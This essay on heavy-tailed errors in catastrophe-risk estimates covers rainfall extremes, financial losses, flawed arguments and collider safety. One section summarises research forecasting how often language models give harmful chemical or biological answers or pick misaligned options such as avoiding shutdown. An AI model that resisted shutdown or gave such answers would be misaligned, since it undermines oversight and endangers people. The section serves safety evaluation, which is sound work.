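With exponential tails and s = 0.97, the chance that an estimate is more than k times too low is half of k^(−0.45). This is a power law, so the error factor is of the Fréchet type. The shortfall is the logarithm of that factor, so it has an exponential tail and is of the Gumbel type. For the same reason, Koutsoyiannis lists the exponential and gamma distributions under Gumbel but the log-gamma, whose logarithm follows a gamma distribution, under Fréchet.

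With Student-t errors, the power law holds for the logarithm of the error factor, and the tail of the error factor itself falls more slowly than any power. Smith and Weissman give an example with this kind of tail, F(x) = 1 − 1/ln x, whose maximum has no non-degenerate limiting distribution, however it is shifted and rescaled.

The statement that errors have power-law tails is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the power law holds for the error factor or for its logarithm. If it holds for the factor, and s is 0.97, the lowest of a thousand estimates is typically about 2.5 million times too low. If it holds for the logarithm, with ν = 3 and the same middle half, the lowest is typically about 16 billion times too low.

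### Typical shortfalls compared

To isolate the effect of the tail, the distributions being compared need the same width in the middle. The standard deviation measures this width poorly, because when tails are fat it depends heavily on a few extreme values. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the values, is not affected by them. In the next table, all four distributions have the interquartile range of a normal distribution with σ = 1, so half of all estimates lie within a factor of 4.7 of the truth. The exponential column uses the Laplace distribution, which is two exponential curves placed back to back. The entries are medians of the largest shortfall, in orders of magnitude.

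| Number of actors | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 1.26 | 1.82 | 2.61 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 1.33 | 2.46 | 4.17 | 4.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 6.40 | 10.20 |

Take the entry for a hundred actors with Student-t errors. The median of the largest shortfall is the value that a single actor exceeds with probability 1 − 0.5^(1/100) = 0.00691. With three degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding t is

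1/2 − (1/π) × [arctan(t/√3) + (t/√3) / (1 + t²/3)]

which equals 0.00691 when t = 5.20. The upper quartile of this distribution, the value that a quarter of draws exceed, is 0.7649, whereas that of the standard normal is 0.6745. To give both the same middle half, every t has to shrink by a factor of 0.6745/0.7649 = 0.882. The result is 5.20 × 0.882 = 4.59, so the lowest of the hundred estimates is typically about 39,000 times too low. With normal errors it would be 290 times too low.

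With five actors, heavy tails hardly change the typical lowest estimate. Replacing normal errors with Student-t errors moves it from 13 times too low to 17 times too low, while doubling the spread of the normal errors would make it 180 times too low. With a hundred actors, Student-t errors reduce the lowest estimate almost as much as doubling the spread, which would make it 84,000 times too low. With a thousand actors, Student-t errors make it 10.2 orders of magnitude too low, compared with 6.4 for the doubled spread.

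The extreme value type does not reliably indicate which errors are worse in a small group. In groups of three to about forty actors, the exponential errors, which are of the Gumbel type, produce a lower minimum than the Student-t errors, which are of the Fréchet type. A power law exceeds an exponential only far out in the tail, and a small group seldom draws errors that large.

The medians hide another difference, which is how much the lowest estimate varies from group to group. Nine times out of ten, the largest of a hundred normal shortfalls lies between 1.9 and 3.3. With Student-t errors the range is 2.6 to 11.3. This variation matters even for five actors when the project is very dangerous, because starting it then takes an unusually large error. In the gene-drive case, where the action threshold is 0.1%, five laboratories with a spread of 1 give these results:

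| True risk | Chance of a release, normal | Chance of a release, Student-t | Expected loss, normal | Expected loss, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 61% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 11% | 24% | 10.8 | 24 |
| 50% | 1.7% | 13% | 8.6 | 65 |

At a true risk of 1%, the two kinds of error are almost equally dangerous. At 50%, a release is more than seven times as likely with Student-t errors as with normal errors. The expected loss peaks at a true risk of about 11% with normal errors, but with Student-t errors it keeps rising as the true risk approaches certainty. The results for very high risks should not be taken literally, since people presumably make fewer hundredfold errors about a danger that is more likely than not to occur. Even so, the argument for worrying mainly about the spread in small groups holds only for projects whose true risk is fairly close to the threshold.

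### How slowly normal errors reach their limit

Fisher and Tippett noticed that the maximum of normal draws approaches its Gumbel limit extremely slowly. In 1979 Peter Hall proved that the largest gap between the maximum's exact distribution and the Gumbel distribution is less than 3/ln N, and that no choice of location and width can make the gap shrink faster than in proportion to 1/ln N. For N up to 20 the bound is above 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information for groups of the size that usually matter here.

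Gasull and colleagues reduced the bound to 1/ln N by choosing better constants, and they also calculated the gap itself. With their constants it is about 1.8 percentage points for ten draws, 1.5 for a thousand and 0.5 for ten billion, whereas with Hall's constants it is 15 points for ten draws and 1.5 for ten billion. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, derived the exact rate for a convenient pair of constants that textbooks often give. With those constants, the gap shrinks as (ln ln N)²/(16e × ln N), which is slower than 1/ln N.

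A gap of 1.8 percentage points matters little near the middle of the distribution, but in the tail it can be many times the true probability. With Gasull and colleagues' constants, the Gumbel curve for the largest of ten normal shortfalls has a median of 1.46, close to the true 1.50. In the tail, the chance that at least one of ten actors with σ = 1 makes an estimate more than 10,000 times too low is about 1 in 3,200, while the Gumbel curve gives about 1 in 270.

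Fisher and Tippett also found that, for a finite number of normal draws, a Weibull-type curve fits the maximum better than the Gumbel curve that the maximum approaches for very large N. Smith and Weissman explain that the best shape parameter is about −1/b_N², where b_N is the one-in-N value. The shape parameter is −0.18 for a hundred draws and moves towards zero as N grows. The error of this approximation shrinks as 1/(ln N)², compared with 1/ln N for the Gumbel curve. A Weibull-type curve has an end point, so a plot of the lowest estimates from groups of a hundred would appear to have a floor, although normal errors have none.

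Normal errors need no approximation, because the formula [1 − Φ(z)]^N is exact for any group size. The limit theorem is more useful for comparing growth rates than for calculating the shortfall of a particular group.

### What a few dozen estimates can reveal

Anyone who wants to know which type applies to real errors has to infer it from a small sample. Suppose that thirty people have estimated the same risk, that the true probability is now known, and that the middle half of their errors is as wide as in the table of shortfalls above. Under the Student-t distribution, 4.2% of errors lie more than three orders of magnitude from the truth in either direction, compared with 4.6% under the exponential. Both imply one or two errors of that size among thirty estimates, so counting them cannot distinguish a Fréchet tail from a Gumbel one. The two distributions differ noticeably only beyond about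 five orders of magnitude, where the Student-t has 1.1% of its errors and the exponential 0.6%. But 72% of groups of thirty with Student-t errors would contain no error that large, as would 84% of groups with exponential errors.

Normal errors are easier to rule out than to confirm. Only 0.27% of values in a normal distribution lie more than three spreads from the center, so thirty estimates would include one that far out 8% of the time, compared with 73% for Student-t errors. Such an outlier is therefore good evidence against normal errors, but its absence is much weaker evidence for them, because 27% of groups with Student-t errors would not have one either. These figures assume that the observer knows the spread, which in practice has to be estimated from the same thirty estimates.

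The standard tool for measuring a power-law tail is the Hill estimator. It divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of the ratios. The result estimates γ, which is 1/ν for Student-t errors. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) notes that the estimator has a standard deviation of γ/√k even if the tail is an exact power law. With ν = 3 and the five largest shortfalls out of thirty, γ is 0.33 and the estimator's standard deviation is 0.15. A range of two standard deviations on either side would include any ν from 1.6 to 28. The errors have an infinite standard deviation at ν = 1.6 and are nearly normal at ν = 28.

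Using more of the sample reduces the noise but introduces a bias, because values nearer the middle do not follow the power law. Lederer and colleagues call choosing k notoriously difficult and propose a rule that aims for a good enough value instead of the best one. Narrowing the range for ν to between 2.5 and 3.75 takes about a hundred values from the tail, which means 2,000 estimates if the power law holds only for the most extreme 5%. The problem extends beyond the Hill estimator. Heyde and Kou, in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, find that the popular methods in finance and telecommunications have surprising difficulty distinguishing exponential tails from power-law tails, and need very large samples to do so.

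Hydrologists have faced this problem with much better data than anyone has on estimates of catastrophe. For decades most of them used the Gumbel distribution for annual maximum rainfall, and most textbooks covered no other. Koutsoyiannis showed that records of a few decades can make the Gumbel type look right when the true distribution is of the Fréchet type. This mistake is unsafe because the Gumbel distribution gives the lowest estimates for the rare storms that dams and drains have to withstand. His analysis of 169 of the world's longest rainfall records, each covering 100 to 154 years, supported the Fréchet type. Later studies still disagreed, and Serinaldi and Kilsby (2014), in *Rainfall extremes*, tried to reconcile them by examining how the apparent tail depends on the length of the record and on the threshold above which a day's rain counts as extreme.

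A sample that looks normal in the middle may also come from a distribution with a different tail. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, a post introducing the limit theorem to forecasters, includes a calculator for such mixtures, with a normal distribution near the centre and, optionally, a power law further out. Thirty estimates from such a mixture would come almost entirely from the normal part, so we could learn nothing about the tail from them.

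Catastrophes pose a further difficulty because their true probabilities are not revealed. Observers see the estimates but not the log errors, and they cannot detect an error that the whole group shares. Pooling estimates of many different hazards does not solve this, since the hazards differ in their true probabilities and a very low figure may reflect either a large error or a tiny risk. Morozov studied a related problem in economics, finding the most extreme members of a population from noisy measurements. Noise averages out when one estimates a mean, but not when one looks at the extremes. The largest measurement behaves like the largest true value only if the noise has a light enough tail compared with the true values. Studying errors in risk estimates is the reverse task, because the noise is of interest and the variation in true risks obscures it. Direct evidence on the tail of the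 errors therefore has to come from quantities whose true values people eventually learned.

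## Extrapolating from ordinary events to catastrophes

Analysts estimating the probability of a catastrophe often have good records of ordinary events but none of the catastrophe itself. They fit a curve to the ordinary events and extrapolate it to the catastrophe. The curve can match the data closely and still be wrong by several orders of magnitude at that extreme, even if the arithmetic is correct.

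### A small error in the standard deviation

Suppose a river's highest level each year follows a normal distribution, and engineers want the chance that it will rise above a dyke. They know the average level but have underestimated the standard deviation. The table shows how far off their estimate is for dykes of different heights, with height measured in units of the standard deviation they assumed.

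| Height of dyke above the average level | Estimated chance per year | True chance if the standard deviation is 1.1 times the estimate | True chance if it is 1.5 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.5 times higher | 4 times higher |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.4 times | 17 times |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 4.4 times | 120 times |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 9.6 times | 1,500 times |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 6,400 times | 1.7 trillion times |

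The probability in a normal tail falls roughly as e^(−x²/2s²), where x is the distance from the average and s is the standard deviation. Because the exponent contains x², the same error in s changes the estimated probability by a far larger factor at larger x. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the assumed one, the log error is about −0.12x² − 0.18, with x measured in assumed standard deviations. This is −3.2 at five standard deviations and −12.2 at ten.

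Short records can easily produce such errors. Thirty years of data typically give a standard deviation that is off by about 13%. Suppose that five teams each study a different river, using thirty years of data, and that all five rivers have the same distribution of levels. The lowest of their five estimates of the chance of a flood is typically 2.5 times too low for a dyke two true standard deviations above the mean level, and 160 times too low for a dyke five standard deviations above it, even though every team has fitted the right kind of curve.

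### Averaging over an unknown standard deviation

Engineers who are unsure of the standard deviation should average the chance of a flood over the values they consider possible, instead of using only their best guess. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be the estimate multiplied by 1.5 or divided by 1.5, and the dyke is five estimated standard deviations high. The chance of a flood is 1 in 2,300 in the first case and 3 in 100 trillion in the second. The average is about 1 in 4,700, which is 750 times the original estimate. Almost all of the average comes from the case in which the river varies more than expected, so the two possible errors do not cancel.

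The same averaging over a continuous range of values produces a Student-t distribution. Let λ = 1/s² be the precision, the reciprocal of the variance. For a given λ, the normal density at a distance x is proportional to √λ × e^(−λx²/2). Suppose that the engineers' uncertainty about λ follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with density proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ). Multiplying the two and averaging over λ gives

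∫ λ^(α−1/2) × e^(−λ(β + x²/2)) dλ, which is proportional to (β + x²/2)^(−(α+1/2))

This is a Student-t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom. It has a power-law tail even though every curve in the average is normal. A flood of very large height x is likely only if the precision is about 1/x² or lower, and under the gamma distribution the probability of such a low precision is proportional to x^(−2α).

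If the engineers begin with no view of the standard deviation (formally, a flat prior on its logarithm) and know the average level, the degrees of freedom equal the number of years in the record. With ten years of data, the chance that next year's flood will exceed the average by more than five estimated standard deviations is about 1 in 3,700. With thirty years, it is 1 in 86,000. It approaches the 1 in 3.5 million given by a normal distribution only as the record becomes very long.

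The economist Martin Weitzman took the same step for climate change in 2009. Scientists have to infer from limited evidence the spread of possible warming for a given rise in carbon dioxide, so the forecast should have a fat tail. Weitzman combined this with the usual economic assumption that losses hurt more and more as people approach having nothing. The expected loss then has no upper limit for any finite record, however long. To get a finite answer, the analyst has to cap how bad the worst outcome can be, and the answer depends on that cap.

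### Errors about errors

The averaging above treats the uncertainty about the standard deviation as known. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, object that this uncertainty is also an estimate with its own error, that this error is an estimate too, and so on without end. In their simplest model, the true standard deviation is either 1 + ε or 1 − ε times the estimate, with equal probability. Each further layer multiplies it by another 1 + ε or 1 − ε. After n layers, the forecast is an average of 2^n normal curves. The table shows the factor by which this multiplies the probability that a value will exceed a given number of the original standard deviations.

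| Error rate ε | Layers | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1.02 times | 1.2 times | 7 times |
| 1% | 25 | 1.09 times | 1.9 times | 3,300 times |
| 10% | 5 | 2.7 times | 150 times | 1.1 trillion times |
| 10% | 25 | 8.6 times | 5,300 times | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ times |

(The paper prints the two error rates the wrong way round; a direct calculation gives the order shown here.)

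With a constant error rate ε, n layers of uncertainty multiply the variance of the forecast by (1 + ε²)^n, which grows without limit as layers are added, however small ε is. Taleb and Cirillo also examine error rates that shrink. If the first is 20% and each later one is 0.9 times the one before, the variance rises to only 1.23 times the original, but the average fourth power of the deviations, which depends heavily on extreme values, more than triples. The curves averaged in this forecast have standard deviations no more than 6.7 times the original, so the tail is thin again sufficiently far out. Taleb and Cirillo also allow analysts to stop after a few layers, provided they declare this as a subjective choice made in advance.

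Taleb and Cirillo note that many independent multiplicative errors make the precision roughly lognormal. Averaging over a lognormal precision gives no simple formula, so they replace the lognormal with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and relative width, which again gives the Student-t distribution, with its power-law tail. They regard this as a cautious approximation because the lognormal has the heavier upper tail. But extreme values arise when the precision is very low, and near zero the gamma distribution has far more weight than the lognormal. If the standard deviation is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 either way, the chance of exceeding five original standard deviations is about 1 in 1,700 with a lognormal precision and about 1 in 200 with the gamma replacement, compared with 1 in 3.5 million if one ignores the uncertainty. Uncertainty about the standard deviation greatly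 raises the tail probability in both cases, but the power law comes from the gamma replacement.

*The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb, 2012), an earlier and more guarded version of the argument, held that nested errors always fatten the tails but produce power laws only under some conditions. *The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2025) extends the conclusion to risk management, scientific modelling and AI safety. Its paradox is that the future is "structurally more extreme than the past". The claim is about forecasts, which should have fatter tails than the curve that best fits past data because they have to allow for errors in that curve. It does not imply, for example, that rivers will flood more often than they used to.

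### The rainfall in Vargas

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell on the coast of Vargas in Venezuela, almost three times the previous daily record. The floods and mudslides killed an estimated 30,000 people (Coles and Pericchi, 2003, *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*). Earlier analyses had given no particular cause for concern.

The rain gauge at Maiquetía airport had annual maxima going back to 1951 and daily readings from 1961. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, compare the estimates that different methods would have given from the data before the disaster. The return period is the average number of years between events at least as large as this one. The last column converts it into the chance of at least one such event in 50 years.

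| Method, using data from before the disaster | Return period | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel distribution, best fit | 17.6 million years | 1 in 350,000 |
| Gumbel, Bayesian average | 2.17 million years | 1 in 43,000 |
| Free tail parameter, best fit | 4,280 years | 1.2% |
| Free tail parameter, Bayesian average | 660 years | 7% |
| The same, using daily readings | 260 years | 17% |
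| The same, with separate wet and dry seasons | 130 years | 32% |

A Gumbel fit sets the shape parameter ξ to zero. Letting the data determine ξ shortens the return period about 4,000-fold. The Bayesian fit shortens it by another factor of six by averaging over all plausible parameter values instead of using the best ones, as in the example of the dyke. The same averaging shortens the Gumbel figure about eightfold but still leaves it above two million years, because the averaging accounts for uncertainty in the parameters but not in the choice of a Gumbel curve. The last two steps use information that annual maxima discard. A year may have several extreme storms, and the heaviest rain may come in a distinct season.

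If six analysts had each used one of these methods, their estimates would have spanned about two orders of magnitude, even though all six relied on the same rain gauge. Analysts who share a data source can therefore still make different errors. An authority that followed the most optimistic of the six would have treated the storm as impossible.

Nobody knows the true return period. Coles and Pericchi's estimates use only data from before the disaster, but they developed the model afterward, and they concede that it is easy to be wise after the event. Their assumption of two seasons was clearly open to criticism, so Sisson and colleagues let the data determine the number of seasons and got practically the same result, 129.6 years. With the 1999 storm included, the return period falls to about 70 years. *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling* (2003), which Coles and Pericchi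 wrote with Sisson, also examined rainfall totals over several days, because heavy rain on successive days made the disaster worse, and reached broadly similar conclusions. Records may also lack the most important events. In Venezuela one extreme storm broke the rain gauge, so the next day's rain, also extreme, went unrecorded.

Something similar happened in Nicaragua in 1998, when Hurricane Mitch brought more than twice as much water into Lake Managua as any earlier storm on record. From the data before Mitch, the best Gumbel fit gives a return period of about 820,000 years for an inflow that large, and a Bayesian fit that lets the tail shape vary gives 311 years. Two analysts had earlier found that the Gumbel distribution fitted the lake's record poorly, and had removed the smallest observations until it fitted.

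Hydrologists have objected to free tails. For San Juan, Puerto Rico, the Bayesian fit implies more than a metre of rain in one day about once in a thousand years. That much rain may be physically impossible, and building for it would be very expensive. In response, Sisson and colleagues test a version that cuts the distribution off at a physical maximum, but they recommend it only where the maximum is firmly known. The objection matters more for the size of a thousand-year storm than for the Vargas disaster, since 410 mm of rain in a day was evidently possible.

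### Moves of 25 standard deviations

By August 2007, a large Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, blamed "25-standard deviation moves" on several consecutive days. Commentators took this to mean something that happens once in 100,000 years. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that, under a normal distribution, even a loss of eight standard deviations should occur less than once in the history of the universe. A loss of 25 has a daily probability of about 3 × 10^(−138), or one trading day in 1.3 × 10^135 years, which the paper compares to winning the national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

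If the true standard deviation had been eight times the one in the bank's model, moves of that size would have occurred about once every four or five years. An eightfold error in the standard deviation therefore produces an error of about 134 orders of magnitude in the probability.

Dowd and colleagues reject the defence that real losses have fat tails, arguing that even a probability 10^100 times higher would be negligible. Their argument depends on how fat the tail is. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, a loss of 25 standard deviations occurs about once in 300 years, which is rare but not absurd. Several such losses in a row would still be nearly impossible if daily losses were independent, so the more natural explanation is that the market had become far more volatile than the model assumed.

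Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) draws a similar lesson from the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998. The book reports that at least two of the fund's partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event (ten standard deviations). Taleb uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to ask whether the normal distribution could still be right. The chance of such a loss is about 1 in 10²³ under a normal distribution and 1 in 4,800 under a fat-tailed alternative, the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Someone who had thought the fat-tailed model a billion times less likely than the normal one should favour it by more than 25 billion to one after a single such loss. An event that a model makes nearly impossible is therefore much stronger evidence that the model is wrong than that someone was unlucky.

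*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) avoids choosing a distribution by using inequalities that set a maximum for the probability of a misfortune. It applies them to the Dow Jones share index from 2015 to 2022, when daily returns had a standard deviation of about 1.19%. Under a normal distribution, a one-day loss of 15% has a chance of about 5 in 10^37. Cantelli's inequality, an elementary bound that holds for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, allows a chance of up to 0.6%, which would mean more than one such loss a year. That bound is too loose to be much use to an investor. The mean and standard deviation alone are compatible with any probability between zero and 0.6%, so a more precise estimate depends on the choice of distribution.

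### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

Disasters are too rare for anyone to check whether a forecast of their probability was accurate. Researchers can test forecasts of rare events on language models, where they can generate as many examples as their budget allows. Developers have a practical reason to run these tests, because they try a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it, and users then send it billions.

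*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, although a single test would almost certainly show a refusal. The highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows, and the paper aims to predict this maximum from a much smaller sample.

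They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, so the chance of exceeding a high score falls exponentially. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set to estimate the rate, then extend the line to make the forecast. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the highest value is typically 10^(−8) among 100 queries and 10^(−4) among 1,000, the exponent has halved, so the method forecasts 10^(−2) among 10,000 queries and 10^(−1) among 100,000. A behaviour that testers would almost never see could therefore become common for at least one query.

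For the main experiments, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues took 100 to 1,000 queries as a test set and forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for some quantities. They used several Claude models from 2024 and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute directly. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set. A second group of experiments measured how often a model chose the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions, such as avoiding a shutdown, under different system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model). The entries are average absolute log errors, so 1 means wrong by a factor of ten.

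| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful answers | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

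The normal fit does worse because, as in the earlier examples, it estimates the tail from ordinary queries. It also underestimates the highest elicitation probability, which is the dangerous direction of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel tail.

An average log error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasting errors thus appear to have a fat tail, with most forecasts fairly good and a minority very bad. Each line is fitted to ten data points, so an unlucky test set can make its slope badly wrong.

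The Gumbel assumption that failed in Venezuela works better here because Jones and colleagues fit it only to the highest scores and extend it by at most about three orders of magnitude. It also helps that they apply it to the score rather than the elicitation probability, which cannot exceed 1 and so has a different type of tail. They give theoretical reasons to expect a Gumbel tail but do not test in each case whether another type would fit better. If the scores had a power-law tail, the worst queries would become dangerous sooner than forecast. If the scores had an upper limit, some behaviours might not become likely at any scale.

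Developers would need forecasts for billions of queries, far beyond the range in which anyone has checked the method. Jones and colleagues think the method should extend that far with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but the rainfall fits also looked smooth on such plots. The tests also drew the small and large query sets from the same source. Queries after release may come from a different distribution, because users change how they use a model and people who want harmful answers adapt their queries to what works.

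## Flawed arguments behind very small probabilities

The analysts who misjudged the Vargas rainfall calculated correctly but chose the wrong probability distribution. An estimate can also fail because its author left something out, relied on a mistaken theory or made an arithmetic error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such mistakes matter most when the estimated probability is very small.

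Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. Let X stand for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one, and let P(X | A) be the probability of X if A is true. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

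The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. For illustration, Ord and colleagues assume a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, which brings the total to about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

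The same two assumptions have very different effects on other reported figures:

| Reported probability | Corrected probability | Reported figure too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% | nothing (very slightly too high) |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | nothing |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | a factor of 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | a factor of 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | a factor of a million |
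| Zero | 1 in a million | no finite factor |

In the last three rows, the corrected figure is almost exactly the product of the two assumed chances. Refining an estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion therefore barely changes the corrected figure, unless the new argument is also less likely to be flawed. A possible flaw matters much less for an estimate of 10%, which would rise to only 10.09% even if catastrophe were certain whenever the argument failed.

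One might object that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the probability. Rearranging the formula shows when it does:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(¬A) × [P(X | ¬A) − P(X | A)]

The correction raises the estimate if catastrophe is more likely under a flawed argument than the report claims, and lowers it otherwise. When the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any plausible value of P(X | ¬A) is higher. When the reported probability is close to one, the correction lowers it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes a hypothetical election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and argues that a sensible reader should be much less sure.

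P(X | ¬A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed, is the hardest quantity to estimate. In a later blog post, *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards*, Sandberg suggests that it is usually close to what one would have believed without the argument. Two readers who agree about how often arguments fail can therefore reach very different total probabilities if one of them thought the disaster much less likely to begin with.

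### How often arguments fail

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues consider separately whether the theory is adequate (T), whether the model is adequate (M) and whether the calculation is correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies that theory to particular bodies with measured positions, speeds and masses, and the modeller must decide, for example, whether to include the other planets. The calculation derives a probability from the model. Theories and models need only be accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for most orbits. If the theory, model and calculation each have a 1% chance of failing, the argument has about a 3% chance of failing.

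Hospital drug errors suggest how often people make mistakes in simple calculations when they know that a mistake could kill. In the studies that Ord and colleagues collected, staff made errors in a median of about 5% of drug administrations. Between 15% and 40% of those errors concerned the dose, so about 1% to 2% of doses were wrong. Risk analysts probably do better, since they have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable. They suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, largely because of rounding and transcription errors. Software errors can go unnoticed until conditions become extreme. Programmers took nine years to notice that a search routine in the standard Java libraries failed on very large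 lists.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, is an example of model failure. Its designers at Los Alamos were leading scientists who knew the experiment was dangerous. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear theory, but their model left out the breakup of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

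Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was flawed. In the nineteenth century, he calculated from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, 110 to 225 times his estimate, although his range spanned only a factor of two.

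Retractions give a rough error rate for whole papers. Journals retracted about 0.006% of the biomedical papers in one large database. A statistical model by Cokol and colleagues suggests the figure would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since journals retract a paper only when the flaw is both important and obvious.

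None of these rates comes from assessments of catastrophic risk, and Ord and colleagues concede that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. A flawed paper may also reach a correct conclusion. The evidence makes it hard to defend setting P(¬A) at one in a million for a single complicated argument, but it cannot show whether the right value is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

### Two in a billion a year

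In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet might absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the alarm to a physicist who was trying to calm fears that the collider might create black holes and mentioned strangelets, apparently as an afterthought.

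Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used similar collisions in nature to bound the risk from RHIC. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, occasionally collide almost head-on, so anything they create moves slowly, as it would in the collider. If such collisions made strangelets, the galaxy's magnetic field would hold them in place until the surrounding gas formed stars, and each strangelet would then consume its star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below 10^−19 per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so the bound is 2 in a billion per year.

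Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that this misreads their result. If the true risk were equal to their upper bound, the Earth would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed during that time.

According to Ord and colleagues, the bound also depends on about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is 1.5 million times the bound. To keep the added risk below 2 in a billion, P(X | ¬A) would have to be less than about 1 in 1.5 million.

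In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the official assessment, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues had already noted that the bound of Dar and colleagues fails if strangelets decay after more than about a ten-millionth of a second. Strangelets made in space would then vanish before any star formed, but one made on Earth might last long enough to do harm. Jaffe and colleagues did not think this made a disaster any more likely, because a dangerous strangelet would still have to satisfy four conditions that theory makes improbable, such as having a negative charge. In terms of the formula, they were arguing that P(X | ¬A) is tiny. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) also found ways the bounds could fail that did not affect the theoretical case.

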